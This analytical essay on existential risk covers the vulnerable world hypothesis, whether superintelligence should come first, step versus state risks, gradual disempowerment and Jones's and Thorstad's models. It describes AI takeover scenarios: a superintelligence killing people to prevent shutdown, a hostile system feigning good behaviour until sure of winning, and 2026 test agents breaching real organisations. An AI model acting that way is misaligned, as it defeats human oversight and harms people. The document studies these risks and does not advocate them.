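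Under the formula, halving the number of people with destructive motives would also halve the hazard rate, but at a rate of 100% a year this would mostly just postpone the disaster. Bostrom also considers technologies whose power is unknown in advance. If a new weapon lets one person kill a million people, he thinks it might about as easily let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could then lie anywhere in a range of nearly four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers shifts their number by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which lowers the chance of devastation by about 8 percentage points. Bostrom's rough figure is a reduction of 5% or 10%.

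A vulnerability of this kind lasts until people can afford a good enough defence or lose the ability to make the weapon, and it is permanent if neither happens. So engineered pathogens, like nuclear weapons, are a step risk only for people who can still decide whether to develop the technology. Some of this technology already exists, so part of the lasting state risk has probably begun.

### Objections to the vulnerable world hypothesis

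Humanity's survival of its many inventions so far is weaker evidence that there are no black balls than it might seem, because the inventions still to come are not a random sample of all inventions. People have already made most of the inventions that need only simple tools, and later ones may give individuals far more power. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

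Even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, it may not imply much existential risk. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or halving world output for more than a decade, and humanity could recover from many such events. He mentions a stricter version that concerns existential catastrophe, but that version needs a stronger argument, because a weapon that destroys cities might never kill everyone or prevent recovery.

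A different objection is that the urn leaves out how inventions affect one another. Whether a technology is a black ball depends on what other technologies people have. An engineered virus would be much less dangerous in a world with very fast vaccine production, good protective equipment and clean indoor air. If every dangerous invention has some antidote, the danger depends on which arrives first and how far apart they arrive. Suppose a defence takes twenty years of research after the weapon appears. Doubling the pace of research would shorten the dangerous period to ten years and halve the accumulated hazard. On this view, fast technological progress makes people safer, and trying to restrain it is a mistake.

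This is a good argument against treating every invention as a separate gamble, but it holds only if there are enough antidotes and enough time to use them. Faster research does not help with a hidden danger that strikes on first use. Some defences also take a long time to manufacture and install after they are invented. Faster progress might raise N more quickly than defences can reduce the harm. Bostrom also allows that some weapons may keep their advantage over defences even when technology is close to its limits, in which case faster progress would not remove that advantage.

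The most serious objections concern his remedies. He sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives, and argues that a general defence would need extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that, at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

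Such a system could help a despotic regime stay in power indefinitely, and so might itself cause an existential catastrophe. A world government could also make a bad decision about technology and have no rival that had chosen differently. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and does not claim that surveillance or world government would be desirable overall. He does suggest that a careful project started in calm times might forestall a worse one started in a panic. That is possible, but it requires a lot of trust in whoever inherits the system. Narrower precautions, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the people who work with them, are much easier to justify.

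### The argument for superintelligence first

If several dangerous steps lie ahead, taking them in a different order might change the total risk. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), used this thought to argue for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, and he returned to it in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. The argument has four premises:

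1. People will probably develop both technologies sooner or later, if both are feasible.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well would remove most of the danger from nanotechnology, because it would make fewer mistakes than humans and would be better at recognising and taking precautions.
3. Nanotechnology would not do the same for superintelligence. Anyone who survived the first step would still have to take the second.
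4. The launch risk is about the same in either order.

Humanity therefore runs one large risk if superintelligence comes first and two if it comes second. Let b be the risk from the other technology and r the risk from launching superintelligence. The chance of surviving is (1 − b)(1 − r) if the other technology comes first, and 1 − r if superintelligence does. With illustrative values of 5% for b and 10% for r, the chances are 85.5% and 90%.

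The first premise is more plausible for some technologies than for others. Advanced biotechnology has so many medical uses that people will almost certainly keep developing it. Mirror molecules can serve most of the uses of mirror life, so people may manage never to create mirror life itself. If humanity can avoid a risk altogether, there is less reason to hurry towards something that would protect against it. If there is only an even chance that anyone will ever take the other step, b should count for half as much.

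The second premise holds only if the superintelligence is both safe and able to protect everyone. If it merely gave its owners an advantage in a war, it might leave the other dangers in place or make them worse.

The third premise seems right, but other technologies could still change the launch risk. Nanotechnology might produce much faster computers, and better hardware reduces the skill needed to build a dangerous AI. That would strengthen the argument for developing superintelligence first. But biotechnology might one day improve human intelligence, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could make AI less risky. That would be a reason to develop some biotechnology first.

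### Arriving first and arriving less prepared

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Developing superintelligence first may mean developing it sooner, with less time to make it safe. Let r₁ be the launch risk if superintelligence comes first and r₂ the launch risk if it comes second. Coming first is then safer only if

r₁ < r₂ + b(1 − r₂).

With b at 5% and r₂ at 10%, r₁ has to be below 14.5%, so the order-of-arrival argument justifies accepting a launch risk up to 4.5 percentage points above r₂. If the other technology has only an even chance of ever arriving, the limit falls to about 12.3%. Whether hurrying would push the launch risk past the limit depends on how fast safety research is progressing, and Bostrom's argument alone cannot settle that.

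McAleese thinks the other step risks are the strongest reason to hasten superintelligence, because the state risks are much smaller. He worries about these step risks because humanity may not be competent enough to handle technologies like synthetic biology without help. That is plausible, but a civilisation with such poor judgement about biology may also have poor judgement about superintelligence, so the same weakness would raise both b and r₁.

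Another difficulty is that AI can speed up the technologies it is supposed to overtake. *The Straits Times* reports that progress in AI and synthetic biology is already bringing mirror life closer. According to kz24.news, *The Economist* has proposed limiting AI systems that could help with such research, banning funding for it, and checking orders for unusual biochemical components.

Suppose the other technology would arrive g years before superintelligence. If people bring superintelligence forward by x years, and this also brings the other technology forward by kx years, the gap shrinks to

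g − (1 − k)x.

With a gap of ten years and k = 0.5, people would have to bring superintelligence forward by more than twenty years for it to arrive first. If k is 1 or more, no amount of acceleration can change the order, and hurrying would leave less time to prepare for both dangers. The value of k depends on what kind of AI research people speed up. Work on general-purpose systems that help all scientists would probably have a higher k than work on a narrow problem.

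The argument is also weaker if part of b comes from a state that has already begun. Superintelligence cannot arrive before a technology that people already have, so it could only shorten their exposure to that technology. That benefit has to be compared with the extra launch risk one year at a time.

People who want superintelligence to arrive before a dangerous biological technology can slow the biological technology instead of speeding up AI. Delaying the biological technology by ten years changes the order as much as advancing AI by ten years, but it doesn't take any time away from AI safety research. This approach depends on whether people can slow one technology without slowing everything else.

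### Differential technological development

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up protective ones. The principle can apply even if people eventually invent everything they can, because they may still be able to influence the order. Ideally, a defence arrives before the weapon it defends against, or as soon as possible afterwards.

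In biology, this could mean speeding up work on disease monitoring and better air filtration while making dangerous tools harder to get. A few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, rather than selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. In nuclear technology, Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make it easier to build bombs in secret.

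Scientists sometimes argue that if they don't develop a technology, someone else will. Bostrom answers that their work must bring the discovery forward at least slightly, since otherwise it would be a waste of time. Even a month can matter if the technology creates a risk every month until defences are ready. If that risk is 1% a month, introducing the technology a month later removes almost one percentage point of risk, provided the defences still arrive on the same date. If the defenders start work only after they see the technology, the delay may achieve nothing.

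The principle is hard to apply because people have to know which technologies are dangerous. In the simple version of the urn, nobody can predict a ball's colour before it is drawn, so nobody can tell which technologies to slow down. Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. The clues are probably quite good for a project that is close to a weapon and very poor for basic science. Hardly anyone working on quantum mechanics in the early 1920s could have predicted nuclear arsenals.

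Many technologies are both dangerous and protective. Cheaper ways to make vaccines might make it easier to produce pathogens, and a rule that slows one could slow the other. Restrictions may also mostly affect people who pose little danger. A company that enriches uranium for power stations will usually obey an international ban, while a government that wants a secret weapon may not. If that happens often, regulation could delay defences more than it delays dangers.

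A dangerous project is also harder to prevent when more people have to agree not to pursue it. If each of 50 laboratories had an independent 2% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. Bostrom and his co-authors call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to act, with consequences for everyone. Scientists have rarely agreed to keep dangerous results to themselves. Szilard persuaded some physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project, but others refused because they wanted credit for their work or thought science should be open. A later attempt to restrict research on bird flu may have drawn more attention to the results.

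International agreements have a mixed record. Countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they have not eliminated nuclear weapons after eight decades of trying. Mirror life looks more like the ozone problem in some ways, because little would be lost by giving it up and many of the relevant experts already want to do so. It is also still difficult to create, so relatively few laboratories would need monitoring at first. Synthetic biology as a whole is a much harder case, since thousands of laboratories use it for valuable work.

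Slowing a technology also only delays it. If a defence is much harder to develop than a weapon, the weapon may eventually arrive anyway and create a state of danger that lasts for decades. Differential development could then delay that state until a better time, such as when great powers are on friendlier terms, but people would still need some other way to end it.

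## Is superintelligent AI a step risk?

The argument for developing superintelligence before other dangerous technologies treats its creation as a single gamble with probability r. This is right only if superintelligence is a step risk, and the argument that it is one has three premises:

1. People can identify a transition from a world without superintelligence to a world with it.
2. Most of the danger from AI comes during that transition or soon afterwards.
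3. The danger from AI then stops, because either the catastrophe has happened or a safe superintelligence prevents other AI systems from causing one.

If all of these are true, the total risk from AI is r, however long the transition takes. Otherwise, some of the risk grows with time, as the risk from nuclear arsenals does.

The premises are easiest to believe under what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the decisive hypothesis. Its supporters usually start from the ideas that a system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, including a pointless one, and that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips has reasons to kill people, since they might turn it off and their bodies contain useful material. Such a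 system becomes an existential threat as soon as it can overpower humanity, and it has a reason to act before anyone can change its goals. The goals of the first superintelligence would therefore largely determine whether there is a catastrophe.

A hostile superintelligence could behave well for years before causing a catastrophe, waiting until it was confident of winning. This would still be a step risk, since the launch would already have settled the outcome, but people would become confident of their safety only gradually. Suppose r is 10% and half of all hostile systems would act within a year. After a quiet first year, the probability that the system is hostile would fall from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

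### A transition with no launch date

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concedes that there may be no specific moment when anyone launches superintelligence. Companies might instead improve their systems, release them and build them into the economy gradually. He models a single launch because it is simpler, and thinks the same considerations should apply to more complicated cases.

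A slow transition can be a step risk, but whether it is depends on why it is dangerous. If the danger comes from reaching each new level of capability for the first time, the total risk is the same however long the transition takes, as it is for a fixed list of experiments. If the danger comes from having powerful and poorly controlled systems at work, a transition with a total risk of 10% over ten years would have a total risk of 19% over twenty.

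Choosing when to take the risk is harder if superintelligent AI arrives through thousands of small releases by competing companies instead of a single launch. Each release may look acceptable on its own, and nobody chooses the total risk. However, developers can learn from small failures and stop partway, which they could not do with a single irreversible launch. This helps only if the small failures come before any catastrophic one and people respond to them.

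### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh is more interested in a route to catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence. On her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, which interact and gradually weaken the institutions society depends on, until another shock causes a collapse from which people cannot recover.

She illustrates this with a scenario for 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

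The hazard rate in this kind of scenario is roughly

h = s × k,

where s is the yearly chance of a severe shock and k is the chance that the shock causes a permanent collapse. AI might raise s, but Kasirzadeh's main concern is that it would raise k. If a severe shock comes once every ten years and k rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the hazard rate rises from 0.001% to 0.1% a year. The shocks are no more frequent than before, but each one is a hundred times more dangerous.

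Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harms to the accumulation of greenhouse gases and of nuclear weapons. Both are state risks, and accumulating AI harms would also be a state risk, with a growing hazard rate. The comparison with greenhouse gases is imperfect because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while a society can rebuild trust or reduce unemployment much faster. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects a general downward trend.

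She considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but not that it would be permanent. Many people would survive the blackouts and wars in her scenario, and she says little about why their descendants could not rebuild. Her case is stronger for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and she does offer a weaker version of the hypothesis that claims only a global catastrophe.

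The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks also differs from the one between step and state risks. An asteroid impact would be sudden and decisive, but asteroids are a state risk. A step could also settle humanity's fate long before anyone noticed the effects. Kasirzadeh's scenario counts against the step-risk argument because its danger grows during years of ordinary AI use, not because its catastrophe is slow.

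### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might happen without any collapse. People could lose control of their future while the economy grew and every AI system did what its owner asked.

Their argument starts from how economies, governments and cultures come to serve human interests. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but these systems also need people to do the work. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator needs enough supporters to staff the police.

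If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from their rivals. Wages would fall as a share of income, and taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which often have less need to listen to their citizens. An automated security force also could not sympathise with protesters.

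AI could cause relative disempowerment or, more severely, absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may still be rich but have little say in what the economy produces or how governments behave. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for scarce resources. Either could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, since humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future.

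Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people would become dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Solving the economic problem this way could therefore make the political one worse. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that technical work on making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough.

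Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this argument and Kasirzadeh's for including only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organise, and societies often restrict technologies that frighten them. Jedlička thinks it implausible that humanity would slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

This is a reasonable criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. People might not resist that early, because the first stages could look like ordinary prosperity.

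Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect an AI breakthrough, even if the breakthrough never happens. A bank run works similarly, in that customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If governments expected a rival to gain a permanent advantage from superintelligence, they might attack before the transition, while they still could.

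Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify because it is more like a drift than a yearly chance of disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process involving many AI systems, with no single defining event. We can again ask whether the danger would continue if nobody invented anything new. If AI progress stopped today, some of the drift might stop too, since people are still needed for most work. If progress stopped after machines could outcompete people at nearly everything, companies and governments would still have reasons to keep replacing people. From that point on, gradual disempowerment would be much like a state risk.

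The speed of the earlier stages also matters. Kulveit and colleagues think societies need time to develop cultural "antibodies" against new dangers, as they slowly did with spam and online radicalisation. If so, reaching the same level of AI twice as fast would increase the total risk, unlike with a pure step risk or a pure state risk.

### AI agents in 2026

AI systems far short of superintelligence have already accessed outside computers without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests.

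These incidents are good evidence that AI can repeatedly cause unauthorised harm before any transition to superintelligence. But they are very weak evidence about the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, because none of them came close to one and nobody knows what fraction of similar incidents would. The breaches happened during tests in which developers had told the agents to hack something, so they are weaker evidence of how often agents would attack outsiders during ordinary work.

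The incidents may be better evidence about the launch risk. If developers cannot reliably confine today's agents, they may find much more capable ones harder to confine. But developers can also learn from the incidents, and a hazard that leads people to take precautions may fall over time, even if the systems become more powerful.

Bostrom thinks that if the world's death rate changes sharply around the time AI reaches human-level ability in all areas, it is more likely to rise than to fall. Specialised systems might help more people make biological weapons or control swarms of drones, and political tension could lead to a major war. He is less hopeful that medical benefits would quickly offset these dangers, because new treatments need long trials. He doesn't predict such a change, but if it happened, the background hazard could be highest just before superintelligence arrives.

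### After the first superintelligence

In a blog post summarising Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, Goff (2025) describes a transition risk as one that disappears once the new technology is established. It is far from clear that the danger from AI would disappear, even if the first superintelligence were safe.

Other developers could launch their own systems. If they all used the same reliable safety method, the first success would be good evidence that later launches were safe too, so the risks would not add up as they do for independent gambles. But a developer trying to catch up might skip the method, and cheaper computers would let more people try over time. Each launch without the method would create a new risk.

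A safe superintelligence might detect dangerous projects and stop them. To do so everywhere, it would need access to laboratories in countries that had not agreed to its supervision, or enough power to ignore their objections. Some people would consider that much power dangerous in itself. The claim that AI risk ends after one successful launch therefore depends on a political outcome as well as a technical one.

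Misuse is an even clearer exception. Even a system that does exactly what its owner wants may be used to build a weapon or seize power. If many people have such systems, the yearly hazard depends on how many of them could cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to try, as with engineered pathogens. Developers could refuse harmful requests or limit access, but these safeguards would have to keep working for as long as the systems existed.

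Suppose the launch risk is 10% and AI still has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year after a successful launch. The continuing hazard would take about 105 years to add as much risk as the launch did, or over 1,000 years if the rate were 0.01% a year. AI could therefore be mostly a step risk over the next few decades even if the danger never quite ended. Over many thousands of years, the same small hazard would become the larger part of the risk unless people or AI systems reduced it further.

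### Jones's model of AI as a state risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers how long people should use an AI that is dangerous for as long as they use it. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by a fraction g each year but has a constant yearly chance δ of causing human extinction. After T years of use, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀exp(gT), and the chance of survival is exp(−δT).

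Jones simplifies this by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone consumes the higher amount forever. T therefore measures how much people use the AI, although it is easier to think of it in years.

Let u(c) be the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming c, with death counting as zero. The best T maximises

exp(−δT) × u(c₀exp(gT)).

One more year of use has a probability δ of losing u(c), and otherwise raises consumption by a fraction g. The best stopping point is where the expected loss equals the expected gain, which gives

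u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ,

where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is now about six, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is roughly $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and gain less from further wealth. People should therefore use the AI until the value of a year of life reaches g/δ, and then stop.

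Jones takes g to be 10% a year and tries values of 1% and 2% for δ, which he calls "completely made up". The results depend heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| γ | Best length of use if δ = 1% | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Best length of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as much | 33% | None |
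| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% more | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% more | 2% | None |

At γ = 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption. The value of a year of life then has to rise from six to ten, which requires consumption to grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. In Jones's model, the best choice is therefore to use the AI for forty years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for that growth. But nobody knows δ, and if it is 2% rather than 1%, the ratio g/δ is only five. A year of life is already worth six, so people should not use the AI at all.

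Jones's paper also models AI as a step risk, where adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk that would be worth taking under this model in each of three cases.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk at γ = 2 or 3. Longer lives are worth much more, because they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. If people also care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the acceptable risk falls towards zero when AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% when AI also halves the death rate, since all later generations would live longer too.

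The two models lead to different plans. With a yearly risk, people can take some of the benefits and then limit the danger by switching the AI off. Starting later does not help, because δ stays the same. With a step risk, switching the AI off after a successful launch would not reduce the danger, and the main way to do so is to prepare before the launch. Jones acknowledges that he has left out safety research, and that it might be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds safety progress to the model. In August 2025, a correction to the code for that extension showed that a pause would be best in some cases that the original results had missed.

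The yearly-risk model fits some dangers better than others because it assumes that people can switch the AI off and keep the wealth it has produced. That might be possible with a controllable system that criminals sometimes misuse, but a hostile superintelligence would not allow it. After gradual disempowerment, people might no longer have the authority to switch the AI off.

Jones also assumes that humanity is completely safe without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise a growing literature, without singling him out, for assuming that technological stagnation is safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping also carries risk, because people remain exposed to them. Jones himself mentions another limitation, which is that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction would be much worse, and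 they would accept less risk than his tables allow.

### Dividing AI risk between the classes

The argument that superintelligence is a step risk is strongest for the danger that the first superintelligence will have the wrong goals. Other dangers from AI depend on time in different ways.

| Danger | Class | Effect of a longer wait for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The first superintelligence has the wrong goals | Step risk | Reduces the danger if safety research makes progress |
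| Other developers later launch unsafe systems | Repeated step risks | Reduces the danger if developers use the time to agree on rules |
| People misuse existing AI | State risk | Prolongs the exposure |
| AI weakens institutions until a shock destroys them | State risk with a growing hazard | Prolongs the build-up unless people repair the damage |
| People gradually lose their influence | Partly a step risk, then a state risk | Gives people time to adapt if the spread of AI also slows |
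| Governments fight over who will get superintelligence | State risk, highest shortly before the transition | Prolongs the danger if the rivals stay close to success |

The last four rows show why it matters at what stage of AI development a delay happens. Waiting while AI is still fairly weak gives researchers more time, with modest added downsides. Waiting until systems are almost superintelligent and in use everywhere, and pausing then, could prolong the period when misuse and political conflict are most likely. However, researchers might learn more from those systems because the systems would closely resemble the one they were trying to make safe.

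Existing AI also contributes to the background hazard. The table of Ord's estimates has no row for this risk because his entire 10% for unaligned AI is listed as a step risk. If one percentage point of that 10% came from AI systems short of superintelligence and accumulated steadily over the century, the total for state risks would roughly quadruple, from 0.32% to about 1.3%.

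## Would a successful superintelligence end the other risks?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese assumes that it would. He reasons that an aligned superintelligence, one with the goals people want it to have, would not be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate every other danger, so the background hazard would fall to zero. Any argument that humanity should hurry to build superintelligence for its own survival needs some version of this claim, because the benefit of launching earlier is avoiding some of that hazard.

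Let h₀ be the yearly hazard without superintelligence and h₁ the yearly hazard after a successful launch. At a constant hazard h, humanity's expected survival is the area under exp(−ht), which is 1/h years. Never launching gives 1/h₀ years, and launching now gives (1 − r)/h₁. Launching now is therefore better only if

r < 1 − h₁/h₀.

The right-hand side is the share of the hazard that success would remove. (Bostrom derives a condition of the same form for individual lifespans.) The table shows the limit on r when h₀ is 0.1% a year, and a second limit for people who care only about getting through the next hundred years.

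| Hazard after success (h₁) | Expected survival after success | Highest launch risk, judged by expected survival | Highest launch risk, judged by the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09% | 1,111 years | 10% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 50% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 8.6% |
| 0 | Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 9.5% |

The two limits differ so much because most of the expected survival time lies many centuries ahead. Halving the hazard justifies a 50% launch risk only if the hazard stays halved for thousands of years. The first limit also compares launching now with never launching. It would be lower if people could launch later at less risk, or become safer in some other way.

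Uncertainty about h₁ can greatly raise the limit when it is based on expected survival. Imagine a 90% chance that success leaves the hazard unchanged and a 10% chance that it cuts the hazard to 0.001% a year. The average hazard after success is then about 0.09%, which suggests a limit of about 10%. But the average survival is 10,900 years, because the 10% of cases with the lower hazard last 100,000 years on average, and that gives a limit of 91%. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably not improve safety could therefore still favour a very dangerous launch. That seems a good reason not to rely on expected survival alone.

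On Ord's estimates, most of the reduction would have to come from risks posed by new technologies, because state risks make up less than 4% of his total for everything except AI. If we treat his figures as steady rates, a superintelligence that ended every state risk but did nothing about new technologies would justify a launch risk of less than 4%.

### Natural risks

Natural risks are the easiest class for a superintelligence to reduce, because volcanoes and asteroids do not respond to what people do. A superintelligence might find a way to deflect even the largest asteroids, or design shelters where people could live through years of failed harvests. McAleese also suggests settling other planets, so that civilisation would continue if Earth were destroyed.

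Settlement would work very well against independent disasters. Suppose that each of two planets has a natural hazard of one in a million a year, and that survivors on one need R years to resettle the other. Humanity dies out only if the second disaster comes during those R years, which happens at a rate of about

2h × hR = 2h²R.

With R at 1,000 years, this is 2 in a billion a year, or 500 times less than the hazard on one planet.

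The calculation fails for disasters that can spread between planets. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a machine in control of the whole Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and he thinks people who had released a deadly pathogen on Earth could also send it to Mars. Settlers many light years away would have more warning, but it would take many millennia to settle that far out. Thorstad also points out that some people worried about existential risk, including Ord, oppose research on asteroid deflection because it could be misused.

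### Rival states

Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars by predicting the consequences of major decisions and helping governments coordinate. Part of this is a technical problem. Disarmament agreements often depend on inspectors being able to catch cheats. If a government gains G by hiding weapons successfully and loses L if inspectors find them, hiding them pays when the chance of detection is below

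G/(G + L).

If the gain from cheating undetected is nine times the loss from being caught, inspectors have to catch cheats at least 90% of the time. A superintelligence might do this by combining satellite images, shipping records and other data that no human team could fully analyse.

A system that can find every hidden warhead for inspectors can also find them for a general planning a first strike. Governments rely on hidden weapons to deter attack, so better detection could make war more likely if only one side had it. Governments would also have to trust the system's reports, and a country might reasonably refuse to disarm on the advice of an AI its rival had built.

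Wealth alone would not solve this either. A comment in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can make countries spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Superintelligence could reduce that fear if rivals shared control of it or if it could guarantee both sides' security. Both are political arrangements, and even a safe AI would not bring them about if its owner preferred to dominate its rivals.

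Climate change is more of a technical problem. Cheap carbon removal would solve most of it even if governments still distrusted one another, although they could argue about who should pay.

### Other new technologies

A superintelligence might be better than humans at foreseeing which inventions are dangerous, but it would also invent things faster. If it makes invention m times as fast and each invention k times as safe, the yearly hazard from new inventions is multiplied by m/k. For example, if invention is ten times as fast and each invention is five times as safe, the yearly hazard doubles.

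That would still be an improvement if there were only a limited number of dangerous inventions to get through, because the total risk would fall to a fifth of its previous level and people would get through them sooner. If dangerous inventions never ran out, doubling the hazard would halve humanity's expected survival time, even though each invention had become safer.

Foresight also has to affect what people do. If a superintelligence only gives advice, it might warn against an invention that somebody then builds anyway. One with the power to stop every dangerous project would be far more effective, but people might not agree to give it that power. Since other step risks make up nearly all of Ord's non-AI total, the size of h₁ depends mainly on whether they would.

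### Thorstad's critique of the time of perils

The belief that superintelligence would bring lasting safety is one version of the time-of-perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall steeply and stay low. Many people who think existential risk is very high also think that reducing it is enormously valuable, because humanity could have a very long future. Thorstad argues that these two views are hard to reconcile unless the time-of-perils hypothesis is true.

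In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At Ord's risk of one in six, this comes to five centuries. At the 20% that Thorstad uses, it is four, and at 0.1% it is 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, and surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The benefit is fr × v/r = fv. Eliminating this century's risk completely is therefore worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel.

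More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. Cutting the risk by 90% in every century, from a starting level of 20% per century, is worth only 45 centuries. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% per century, compared with 495 when it is 2%.

A steep fall in risk makes a much bigger difference. The next table gives Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

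| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Great effort to survive a dangerous period makes sense only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same danger lasted a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the time she had.

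Thorstad thinks the usual reasons to expect such a fall in risk are too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. But some countries have at least 5% of the world's population, so if they started caring about everyone instead of only their own citizens, they would care about at most twenty times as many people. Thorstad thinks that falls far short of what is needed. He also notes that if new technology explains today's high risk, we might expect more powerful technology to raise it further.

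### Replies to Thorstad

A constant risk per century poorly describes risks that humanity runs only once. Step risks make up almost all of Ord's one-in-six estimate. If humanity took all those steps this century and survived, and no new ones followed, the remaining risk would be 0.32% per century and the expected future about 310 centuries. The time-of-perils hypothesis is therefore much more plausible if few dangerous steps remain. However, some steps create lasting state risks, as engineered pathogens probably would, and nobody knows how many dangerous inventions are still to come.

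Another reply is that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance that the risk will soon fall to one in ten million per century adds about 100,000 centuries to the expected future, before allowing for the chance of dying out first. The arithmetic is correct, but the case for reducing risk then depends on a small probability of an extremely long future, as it did with the 91% launch limit, and people who distrust that kind of reasoning will not be persuaded.

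The case could also hold if the value of each century grew rapidly. At a risk of one in six, the expected value becomes infinite if value grows by 20% or more per century forever. Thorstad finds such exponential growth implausible. Even 2.1% economic growth a year would raise average income above 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and happiness does not rise in proportion to wealth.

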